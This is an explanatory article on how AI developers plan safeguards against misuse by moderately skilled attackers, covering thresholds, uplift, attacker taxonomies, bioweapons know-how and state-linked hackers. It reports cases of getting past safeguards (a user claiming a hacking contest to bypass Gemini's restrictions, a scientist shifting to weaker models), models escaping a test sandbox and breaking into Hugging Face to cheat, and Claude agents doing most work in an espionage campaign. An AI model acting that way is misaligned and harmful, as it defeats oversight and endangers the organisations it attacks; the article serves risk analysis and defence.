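# Moderately skilled attackers in AI misuse: between the novice and the state program

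## How AI developers guard against misuse, and the two attackers they usually picture

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. A fraudster may have a chatbot write persuasive emails, or a criminal may use it to break into a hospital's network. Someone may also ask it how to make a biological weapon, which is one of the cases developers take most seriously. The models behind these systems produce text and computer code from a vast store of ordinary technical knowledge, and much of what helps a vaccine laboratory would also help someone making a poison. Removing everything dangerous would therefore remove a good deal of medical and engineering knowledge. Instead, developers try to judge when a model has become capable enough to be dangerous, who could do harm with it, and what safeguards to use against them.

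AI developers plan mostly for two kinds of attacker, the novice and the state program. The novice has at most a basic technical education and no practical experience in the harmful field. A government runs and funds the state program, which has its own staff, facilities and time. Many people fit neither description, such as laboratory technicians, small groups with money, skilled criminals, and hackers who work loosely for a government. Moderately skilled attackers of this kind have real training, experience or money, but lack an expert's mastery and a state's resources. Whether current safeguards cover them depends first on how those safeguards work.

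### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research nonprofit METR.

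Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes the frameworks as nested if-then commitments, in which the developer will take certain measures if a model can do a certain thing. The developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might do what with the system and which steps AI would make easier. The developer uses it to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Staff and outside testers then evaluate new models against that threshold. Some evaluations are automated question sets. In others, experts play the attacker ("red-teaming"). In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with the model while a comparable group works without it.

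Developers have also strengthened safeguards when they could not show that a model was still below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one such case. The company had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed its threshold for weapons, but the model did clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, so Anthropic applied its stricter protections, called ASL-3, as a precaution.

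OpenAI took a similar course with Astra, then an unreleased model, as described in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After several days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyberattack. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules. Unlike thresholds based on the novice, this one concerns what the model can do by itself and assumes no particular attacker.

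The if-then scheme is less precise than it looks. Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of its policy, admitted that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. The rewrite also loosened what the company must do once a threshold is crossed. Anthropic now lists the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and separately recommends a more demanding set to the whole industry, which it will not commit to alone.

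### What uplift measures

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with the resources otherwise available. In an invented example, 100 novices, 100 trained technicians and 100 experts all attempt the same difficult laboratory procedure.

| Group | Succeed without the model | Succeed with it | Extra successes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 novices | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
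| 100 technicians | 20 | 45 | 25 | 2.25 |
| 100 experts | 90 | 93 | 3 | 1.03 |

Novices gain the most when uplift is measured as a ratio, but technicians gain by far the most extra successes. Experts barely change because they hardly needed help. The claim that the model "gives novices the greatest uplift" therefore depends on choosing the ratio as the measure.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, illustrates the same idea with a gate and a ladder. Harm lies behind the gate, and each attacker arrives with a ladder partly built from expertise, money, equipment, materials and staff. AI can add some of the missing rungs. It may explain how to enrich uranium, but it does not supply centrifuges, so the same model can leave a lone amateur far below the gate and bring a well-equipped laboratory up to it.

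How much a model appears to help an attacker depends on the baseline, and developers choose different ones. METR's comparison quotes OpenAI measuring help against the tools available in 2021, and Amazon against public research and existing tools such as internet search. A threshold can also leave open how many people must benefit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 policy, objects that the policy's biology threshold might mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

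### Why developers stack safeguards

A person who wants dangerous help from a hosted model, one that users reach only through a company's servers, may meet six layers of protection, roughly in this order:

1. Model refusals. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Attackers respond with jailbreaks, prompts that lead the model to disregard its training.
2. Input and output filters. Separate programs called classifiers read the request and the answer as they pass, and cut the exchange off if it looks dangerous. Anthropic trained its own on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless conversations, and at first aimed them only at biological weapons.
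3. Account monitoring. Slower but more powerful programs go over conversations afterwards, and investigators ban accounts. This comes too late to block the answer that gave the user away, but it can prevent later ones.
4. Identity checks. The developer verifies who a customer is. Vetted customers, such as an established laboratory, may receive exemptions from some filters.
5. Protection of the weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. A thief who copies them can run the model without any of the layers above.
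6. Controls outside the developer. An attacker with perfect instructions still needs materials, and companies that make DNA to order can screen both the customer and the sequence.

The fifth layer takes much of the effort. In its public account of the ASL-3 measures, Anthropic counts more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that store them. Because the files are so large, copying them out under that limit would take a long time, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, so there is nothing to steal, and the developer cannot monitor users or withdraw the model.

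Developers combine these measures, an approach called defence in depth, because none has proved sufficient by itself. Zhang uses the common comparison to slices of Swiss cheese. A threat may slip through a hole in one slice, but the next slice has its holes elsewhere. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires layers of protection, with each layer catching attempts that got past the previous one.

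Stacking safeguards also suits the danger of weapons. The experts Anthropic consulted judged that AI would mostly contribute through long projects with many exchanges, in which single facts matter little. Someone who must keep asking questions for months gives the slower layers many chances to detect the misuse, though those layers would be nearly useless against a single question. But the Swiss cheese comparison assumes that the layers have holes in different places. If designers had the same attacker in mind for every layer, a very different attacker might find that the holes line up.

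### Why the novice and the state program

Anthropic's 2025 policy uses the two usual attackers to define its lower and upper thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold when it significantly helps "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. It reaches the upper threshold when it substantially improves the work of "moderately resourced state programs" that already have expert teams. The novice in these documents therefore has some technical knowledge. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also includes anyone with a basic technical background in the relevant field in its definition of a novice.

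Developers focus on novices mainly because there are so many of them. Anthropic argued that a model past the lower threshold could greatly increase the number of people who can do this sort of damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve in step. On the invented table's figures, if novices outnumber technicians a hundred to one and equal shares of both groups make the attempt, the novices' small gain produces sixteen times as many new successes as the technicians' gain. OpenAI raised the same worry in June 2025, when it warned that its next models might reach the high-risk level for biology. Fortune (2025) reported that the danger OpenAI named was "novice uplift".

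The frameworks include states for other reasons, partly to mark the limit of what a company can promise. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 announcement that making its models highly robust against misuse by states would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. On theft, it cited the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the top-priority operations of the most capable cyber powers as "currently not possible". A state also already has most of the capabilities it needs, so a model that greatly helps an amateur may add little to what a government laboratory can do.

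Both reasons are sound, but neither applies to the people in between, such as technicians, who are rarer than novices and much easier to stop than states. The pairing also isn't fixed. The upper threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates.

### The claim in five premises

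The claim that current safeguards leave moderately skilled attackers uncovered at every layer needs all of the following to be true:

1. A distinct middle group exists. Its members have enough in common, in ability and in limits, for a developer to plan for them as a class.
2. The group matters for risk. With AI's help, its members would add a noticeable share of the harm to be expected.
3. The frameworks overlook it.
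4. Safeguards that developers built with novices in mind do not stop it.
5. The layers share this weakness, so that an attacker who gets past one is likelier to get past the next.

Frameworks and filters can fail separately. A framework might name moderately skilled attackers while the filters let them through, or omit them while the filters still stop them. If only the filters are weak, the gap is in one layer, and "at every layer" is an overstatement. The premise that frameworks overlook this group already looks doubtful as a general statement, because METR's comparison includes "low and moderate skill actors" in Meta's biology scenarios and a "moderately skilled actor" in Amazon's cyber threshold.

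### Three ways to be uncovered

A threshold about novices determines when safeguards start, but those safeguards may also be meant to stop more skilled attackers. Anthropic made this distinction in 2025, saying that the threshold determines when to upgrade protections, while the required safeguards determine the standard those protections must meet. The same policy that defined a threshold in terms of people with undergraduate degrees also called for security against organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies.

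Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a working scientist who spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic does not accuse the scientist of meaning harm. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the scientist did all of it on the company's weakest class of models, where Anthropic judged the help to be limited and mostly clerical. A safeguard based on a novice threshold therefore limited the help a trained scientist got, but did not cut it off.

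"Uncovered" can therefore mean several things, and each calls for its own repair.

A trigger is late if safeguards switch on when a model helps novices, after it already helps more skilled people. Some evidence supports this order. METR recounts that OpenAI found its o1-preview and o1-mini models could help experts with planning involving known biological threats. OpenAI described only later models, such as deep research, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. An earlier threshold would solve the problem, and some precautions already take effect earlier. Anthropic applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without waiting for proof that they were needed, and Google DeepMind (2025) reports applying some mitigations before a model reaches its critical thresholds.

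Safeguards can be active in time and still be too weak, because their designers built and tested them to resist less capable attackers. Anthropic says its ASL-3 measures against misuse are mainly aimed at people with "relatively modest resources and expertise", while its security measures are meant to stop more capable attackers. In its threat report, the company describes two researchers who used Claude to study and redesign toxins, with little interference from the biology filter. It wrote that this was "by design", because the filter was meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and the toxin work could have led to medicines as easily as to poisons. Turning on the same safeguards at an earlier threshold would not have changed this. Anthropic concluded that frontier biological abilities are safe to offer only to vetted users.

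The plainest of the three is exclusion from scope, where the developer states in its policy that it does not defend against a class of attacker. Anthropic's 2025 security standard excluded state-sponsored programs that target the company specifically, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. It also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as any insider who had standing access to the systems that process the weights or could request it. This definition had little to do with skill, so such a person may well be a moderately skilled attacker. Anthropic reasoned that its weapons scenarios involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from a theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. That argument again depends on the number of people involved, and it loses its force if one capable group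 with a stolen copy could do comparable damage.

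## What makes an attacker moderately skilled

Attackers can count as moderately skilled for different reasons. A technician with ten years of laboratory work has hands-on skill, a gang that breaks into company networks for a living has colleagues and tools, and a few friends with half a million dollars have a budget. None of them can easily turn one kind of strength into another, so an attacker may be far ahead of a novice in one respect and no better in the rest. The word "moderate" is therefore misleading, because it suggests a midpoint on a single scale.

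### Six attributes and their tiers

Zhang's 2026 taxonomy rates an attacker separately on six attributes, with 29 tiers in total, so that people who test models can state which kind of attacker a test imitates.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | 1: types prompts into existing chatbots. 2: runs a model independently. 3: builds tools and workflows around models. 4: alters a model's weights. 5: extends what the field thought possible. |
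| Prior domain knowledge | 1: none that is relevant. 2: knows the concepts and can follow a protocol. 3: has some specific expertise and can plan an approach. 4: carries out and troubleshoots work independently. 5: has intuitive mastery. |
| Organisational capacity | 1: one person, or up to four, doing everything. 2: about 4 to 12 people with an informal leader. 3: 12 to 30 with defined roles. 4: 30 to 100 under central command. 5: 100 or more, with knowledge that outlasts individual members. |
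| Operational infrastructure | 1: what the public can get. 2: restricted equipment that someone else controls. 3: purpose-built facilities of the attacker's own. 4: large, lasting facilities. |
| Financial capacity | 1: under $1,000. 2: up to $50,000. 3: up to $1 million. 4: up to $10 million. 5: more. |
| Time horizon | 1: under a day. 2: up to a week. 3: up to a month. 4: up to six months. 5: longer. |

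"Technical sophistication" here means skill with AI, so an expert chemist who only types questions into a chatbot is in the lowest tier. Domain knowledge is what the person knows without AI's help. Infrastructure is what attackers already have, and money determines what else they could buy.

Zhang based the money tiers on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which puts them in the third tier. The campaigns of Conti, a ransomware gang, fall in the fourth. The time tiers are less reliable because they combine records of how long terrorists planned with figures for how long hackers went unnoticed inside a network, and Zhang acknowledges that these are different phases of an attack.

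The tiers are also hard to apply. In one example, Zhang gives a radicalised graduate researcher the second tier for AI skill, which requires running a model independently, though the researcher has hardly used AI beyond ordinary chatbots. In another, Zhang gives a criminal gang that rents its infrastructure the tier for attackers who own their facilities. If the taxonomy's designer gives ratings that differ from the written definitions by a tier, two companies rating the same attacker may well disagree.

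They do allow an exact definition, though. A moderately skilled attacker reaches at least the third tier for AI skill, knowledge, organisation or money, or at least the second tier for infrastructure, which already means access to things the public cannot get. The attacker also stays below the top tier for knowledge, organisation, infrastructure and money. Patience does not count, since a novice may have plenty of it. These cut-offs are a choice, and changing them can change who belongs to the group. Lowering the money ceiling from $10 million to $1 million, for example, would exclude Conti.

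### RAND's single scale

RAND (2024), by contrast, used a single scale to classify the operations that might steal a model's weights. Its five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, combine differences in attackers' funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definitions to the theft of research ideas.

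The middle group corresponds roughly to OC2 and OC3. An OC2 operation is what one person with broad information security skills could do in several weeks with up to $10,000 and personal equipment. An OC3 operation is what ten experienced professionals could do in several months with up to $1 million and a large stock of attack infrastructure from earlier work. Below them, OC1 covers people with limited expertise, a few days and up to $1,000. Above them, OC4 covers a hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and access to a state's resources, and OC5 covers a thousand people with several years and up to $1 billion.

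The budget is a hundred times larger at OC3 than at OC2. If "several" means four in both definitions, the labour grows about fortyfold, from four weeks of one person's work to more than three years.

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, who have much less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but already have inside access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The category is therefore useful for a security team's budgeting but less so for describing people. It also fits poorly with RAND's rule that each level includes all the abilities of the levels below, because a researcher with a password may be unable to do what an OC2 hacker does.

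An attacker's place on the scale is also a poor guide to how much AI would help them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware at OC3, using estimates from human experts and from language models playing experts. In its estimates, neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently gained more from AI.

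### Know-how that text does not carry

For biological weapons, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, divides people into three groups by what they know. In Zhang's paraphrase, novices have a general education but no specific or practical expertise. Sub-experts have advanced theoretical knowledge and a specialised discipline but have never worked on weapons. Experts have both theoretical knowledge and practical experience.

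Practice matters so much in her scheme because it builds tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing and cannot fully put into words. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she gives the example of biologists who say their cells look happy. They recognise the look but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it too.

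In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes such knowledge as held by individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals have personal skills, sometimes without realising it. A team has communal knowledge that no member holds in full and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation has ways of working that help people learn from each other or prevent it. A newcomer usually picks up personal skill by working beside someone who has it, often for a long time.

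Her main evidence comes from the Soviet weapons program. A Russian institute sent samples and extensive instructions for its anthrax weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan, and the factory still took five years to produce it. Scientists from the institute had to come and work alongside the staff, and adapting the process to local conditions took three of those years. In the interview she adds that leading smallpox researchers at another Soviet facility needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced teachers. American veterans told her that their own program, which started from nothing, needed about two decades. Some former weapons scientists first assured her that terrorists would find the work easy, then changed their minds when she had them go through it stage by stage. (An interviewer who asks about each stage will, of course, hear about more obstacles.)

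Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a novice cannot tell whether a chatbot's written instructions contain a critical error, and that an expert can judge them better but must still test them in a laboratory.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that the barrier is overrated. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and earlier efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. From these cases they identify elements of success that language models can describe in words. The Norwegian case is good evidence that a determined person can master difficult chemistry outside a professional laboratory, but chemicals behave more predictably than living organisms. The Soviet evidence is also limited, because those facilities were trying to produce weapons for a superpower's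 arsenal, and an attacker with smaller ambitions would not face all the same problems.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's classes also omit laboratory technicians, who have practical experience but no advanced theory and so are neither novices nor sub-experts. Batalis's *AI and Biorisk*, which analyzed the tools available in late 2023, used only two classes, the scientifically naive and the scientifically knowledgeable. Workers in drug manufacturing learn to grow living cells and prepare reagents to strict standards, often through a certificate course or a two-year degree. Batalis lists their training as one of the sources beginners can learn from, but someone who has completed it is no longer a beginner.

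### Four attackers under one label

This table applies Zhang's tiers to four imagined attackers, with illustrative ratings. "Knowledge" means knowledge of biology, except for the ransomware crew, where it means knowledge of hacking.

| Attacker | AI skill | Knowledge | Organisation | Infrastructure | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory technician acting alone | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
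| Small funded group with one graduate scientist | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Ransomware crew | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Software engineer with no biology | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

All four meet the definition of the middle group, but there is no attribute on which they all share a tier. When every pair is compared on every attribute, only five of the 36 comparisons match. All four are in different tiers for knowledge.

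The technician can use an employer's equipment but mostly lacks theory and a plan, which a chatbot may be able to supply. The low knowledge rating is doubtful, since a good technician can often troubleshoot an experiment (tier 4) without being able to design one (tier 3). The workplace is the technician's weak point, because a colleague may notice unexplained work and the employer can withdraw access.

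The funded group can buy equipment, but it depends on a single scientist and would lose most of its knowledge if that person left. Its purchases leave records. It also has to work in secret, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge within covert programs. AI might partly make up for this by answering every member's questions.

A ransomware crew already knows how to break in. It wants to work faster and reach more victims, and it is most exposed when it collects the ransom. The software engineer can run and adapt open-weight models but has no laboratory and could not tell a correct answer about biology from a wrong one. The engineer is a novice in biology and belongs in the middle group only if skill with AI counts. Screening DNA orders might stop the engineer or the funded group, but it would not stop ransomware.

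### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement with about 10,000 members in Japan. It put the science graduates among them to work on chemical and biological weapons. Its nerve agent, sarin, killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Nobody is known to have died from its attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin.

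Aum's scientists had good but not exceptional training. The chief chemist had a master's degree, and the head of the biological work had been a graduate student in virology. Both would fall around Zhang's third tier for knowledge, or among Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's sub-experts, which places them in the middle group. But the organisation was well above that group in money and size. Zhang puts the cost of the sarin program at about $69 million in 2026 dollars, and Aum built its own chemical plant.

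With that money, Aum succeeded in chemistry but not in biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the organisational and human obstacles that slowed large state programs also slowed Aum. In the interview she also observes that expertise with one organism hardly carries over to another, so a group that fails with one and switches to another has to start learning again. Aum switched between agents in this way. One organisation is weak evidence, but Aum's record fits the view that tacit knowledge is a bigger obstacle in biology than in chemistry.

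Fear of discovery also hurt Aum's weapons program. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts Aum among the programs in which the threat of an inspection or police action could halt work, or lead people to move equipment and destroy stocks. In January 1995, after a newspaper reported chemical traces near its compound, Aum destroyed much of its chemical stock. That March, it rushed to prepare the subway attack because it expected a police raid.

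The man blamed for the anthrax letters had almost the opposite profile. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores reached American news organisations and the offices of two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The US Department of Justice concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades at an army laboratory, had acted alone. He had died in 2008, before prosecutors brought charges, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from.

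If the department was right about Ivins, the attacker had mastered the subject and could use his employer's laboratory, but had no organisation and little need for money. Most people would call him an expert, which would put him outside the middle group. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley requires experts to have worked on weapons, and Ivins's official work was defensive. Under a strict reading of her scheme, one of the army's leading anthrax specialists was a sub-expert. A definition of an expert based on practical experience "in the harmful field" therefore has to specify whether that field is anthrax or anthrax weapons.

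Neither case is a clear example of the middle group, and together they provide little evidence of how often its members would succeed. Of the four imagined attackers, the technician is most like the sender of the letters. Both work alone and have access to a laboratory, and they differ mainly in knowledge. AI can supply some of that knowledge, at least the part that can be put into words.

### What money can now buy

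Zhang rates money and organisation separately because having a million dollars is different from having ten colleagues who can work together. AI narrows that difference. In April 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 cost $3 per million tokens of output, and a token is about three quarters of a word, so an OC2 budget of $10,000 would buy about 2.5 billion words. Most of them would be useless to someone who could not check them, but hacking attempts are often easy to check because they either get into the system or fail. Zhang cites research by the UK AI Security Institute in which models with larger token budgets succeeded more often at cyber tasks.

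CSIS recounts a case in which models supplied nearly all the skill. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing a hacking test had escaped their isolated environment. They used a previously unknown flaw and, without being told to, broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat on the test.

An attacker's knowledge has also become harder to rate. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models could outperform experts on some biology tasks done on a computer.

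Zhang's tiers still describe a person's own knowledge, because they are based only on what the person knows without AI, but they now predict less well what that person can do. An engineer in the lowest tier for biology might now use AI to produce a plan that looks like a graduate scientist's and still be unable to carry it out.

AI affects RAND's levels differently because they classify operations rather than people. An OC3 operation is comparable to the work of ten professionals, whether people or AI models carry it out. A lone hacker with enough model time could therefore move from OC2 to OC3 without recruiting anyone. The old distinctions should last longer in biology, because model time does not give an attacker hands-on laboratory skill.

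### Drawing lines on a continuum

Moderately skilled attackers are arguably a named stretch of a continuum rather than a distinct group. RAND describes its own attacker levels as thresholds along a continuum, not steps between distinct groups. It keeps the levels because companies and governments need some ranking of attackers to match a model's capabilities to security requirements. A company cannot build a slightly different defence for every possible attacker, so it has to decide which attackers each defence should stop.

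Some places to draw the line are also more useful than others. RAND's experts rated 38 ways of attacking the systems that hold a model's weights, and judged eight of them infeasible for any attacker up to OC3 but feasible at OC4 or OC5. A company that defends only against attackers up to OC3 can therefore leave out protections against those eight. Zhang's infrastructure tiers mark a similar break between borrowing a laboratory, which its owner can close to the attacker, and owning one. The money tiers have no such breaks, since an attacker with $51,000 can do hardly more than one with $49,000.

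The technician and the ransomware crew do not lie along a single line, although the continuum objection assumes that all attackers do. Placing the cut-offs more carefully will therefore not make them a natural class. The middle group is distinct only in a weak sense. It has usable outer limits, but it contains several kinds of attacker who call for different defences. A developer's promise to stop a "moderately skilled actor" is testable only if the developer also names the field and specifies the actor's training, access, money and time.

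## Proxies, contractors and hacktivists who act for or alongside states

Many of the people who hack on a government's behalf are not its employees. A government can also hire a private company, ignore criminals who rob foreigners, or equip volunteers who share its politics. Only the hackers it employs are plainly part of a state program. The others serve a state but may have no more skill or money than an ordinary criminal gang.

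### Who supplies what

| Relation to the state | Skill | Money | Targets | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct employment | The state's own staff | The state | The state chooses | The state treats the work as official duty |
| Paid contracting | A private company | The state pays for results | The state orders some, and the company guesses at others | The state has no wish to prosecute its supplier |
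| Tolerated crime | The criminals | Victims or buyers, who may include state agencies | The criminals choose | The state looks away, and can stop doing so |
| Steered or funded volunteers | Volunteers with basic skill, using tools from better organised people | The state pays for tools and small rewards | Organisers choose, or suggest kinds of victim | The state looks away |

In practice, legal protection is mostly a refusal to prosecute people or hand them over, so it ends at the border.

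CyberAv3ngers looked like a group of hacktivists, people who hack for a political cause. In late 2023 it attacked Israeli-made industrial controllers, the small computers that run equipment such as water pumps. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, identified the name as a "persona" of hackers affiliated with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. In February 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned six officials of the IRGC's cyber command over the attacks. If the Treasury was right, the supposed hacktivists were a front for state employees. The attackers used default passwords on controllers exposed to the internet and had compromised at least 75 devices by January 2024, according to Cybersecurity Help's *FBI warns of Iranian cyberattacks on PLCs*.

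The Chinese company i-Soon sold hacking services. In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against eight of its employees and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Prosecutors allege that from about 2016 to 2023 the company broke into email accounts, phones and servers. Its price to the police and the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, was $10,000 to $75,000 per inbox, and it also trained police officers to hack on their own. Officials ordered some of the intrusions, including some against overseas critics of the government. In other cases i-Soon picked the victim, stole the data and looked for a buyer among at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries.

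The same announcement covered Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, whose case comes closest to tolerated crime. According to the indictments, they and their partners hacked for profit between August 2013 and December 2024, and only some of their customers had ties to the Chinese government or military. The department describes China as a "safe haven" for such people. But one of its prosecutors said that the defendants had been "hacking for the Chinese government for years", and Zhou allegedly sold some of Yin's stolen data through i-Soon. A theft could therefore begin as private crime and become state espionage when an agency bought the data. All twelve defendants were still at large at the time, so no court had tested the allegations.

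In December 2025 the Justice Department alleged that the GRU, Russian military intelligence, had founded, funded and directed the volunteer hacking group CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn (CARR). Someone using an online name associated with at least one GRU officer told CARR's leaders what kinds of victim to attack. The GRU also funded subscriptions to services that knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. CARR had more than 100 members at times, some of them minors. Its attacks on public water systems in several US states damaged controls and spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water.

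The members of NoName057(16), an allied group, included employees of an institute that the Russian president had created in 2018, officially to monitor internet safety for young people. They helped develop DDoSia, a program for flooding targets with traffic, which volunteers around the world ran on their own computers. The group's leaders chose the targets, published a daily ranking of volunteers and paid those at the top in cryptocurrency. Volunteers can still be prosecuted. Prosecutors accuse Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian, of helping both groups. She faced charges in California after her extradition and pleaded not guilty.

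Most pro-Russian hacktivist groups, however, consist of supporters with no direct link to the Russian government, according to a December 2025 joint advisory from the FBI, CISA and NSA, *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*.

### State backing is a poor guide to skill

In these cases, the groups with the closest ties to a state used some of the crudest methods. CyberAv3ngers used default passwords. CARR and its allies searched the internet for industrial equipment with remote access switched on, guessed weak passwords, changed whatever settings they found and filmed the screen. The FBI, CISA and NSA say such groups often misunderstand the processes they try to disrupt and exaggerate the results. By contrast, prosecutors say Yin, who allegedly worked for whoever paid, took part in a break-in at the US Treasury in late 2024.

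Four cases are too few for a statistic, and states also employ some of the best hackers. An attacker who makes an easy break-in may also be capable of a harder one. With CARR, though, low skill seems to have been part of the plan. The three agencies describe it as a platform for attacks that nobody could trace to the state, at a level below that of professional state hackers.

Money is just as hard to interpret. i-Soon took in tens of millions of dollars, which would put it above the $10 million ceiling for moderately skilled attackers. But its lowest price for an inbox, $10,000, equals the whole budget RAND assigns to a one-person OC2 operation. A large company can run small operations, and the budget of a single operation matters more to an individual victim or AI developer than the company's total revenue.

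### How state-linked groups use AI

Hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have all used AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, in several stages of an attack, from studying a target to extracting its data. Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told a US House subcommittee this in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), based on companies' reports about their own users.

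OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to familiar methods to work faster, and were not getting new offensive abilities from its models. In November, Google described a China-linked user who ran into Gemini's safety restrictions, claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, and then received help. Microsoft reported in mid-2025 that North Korean workers who take remote jobs abroad under false identities to earn money for their government used AI to alter the photographs in stolen identity documents.

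By September 2026 Anthropic was describing AI systems that acted more independently. A Russian espionage group, whose activity matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malicious software. If the products detected it, the agents rewrote the software until they no longer did. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Microsoft had separately published a report in July on the group's method of infecting hotel guests' devices through the Wi-Fi, so Anthropic is not the only source for this case.

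Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that individual government employees or contractors increasingly use AI to automate work that once took teams of analysts. According to the article, AI has made surveillance cheaper but has not fundamentally changed whom governments target.

A group in Changsha, China, is much harder to classify. Anthropic identified two of its operators as undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including foreign government agencies, and one of its automated searches turned up more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. Thirteen agents also collected public military and policy documents of the kind that Chinese intelligence wants.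 Yet the group concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, where a hacker should least expect the state to tolerate them. Anthropic calls this espionage but names no sponsor. The students might have been contractors, freelancers hoping to sell what they found, or job seekers building a portfolio.

### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

The most detailed public account of AI use by an alleged state group is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it labelled GTG-1002, using the company's programming agent Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

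A human operator first entered a target. The group's software then divided the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several instances of Claude, which mapped the target's network, found weaknesses, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. A person had to approve the break-in. Claude then collected passwords and other credentials, worked out which systems they opened, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the use of credentials on sensitive systems and decided which data to take. Claude also kept detailed notes so another operator could resume an interrupted attack.

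Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. The group used almost entirely open-source tools for testing network security, and wrote its own code mainly to connect those tools to the model.

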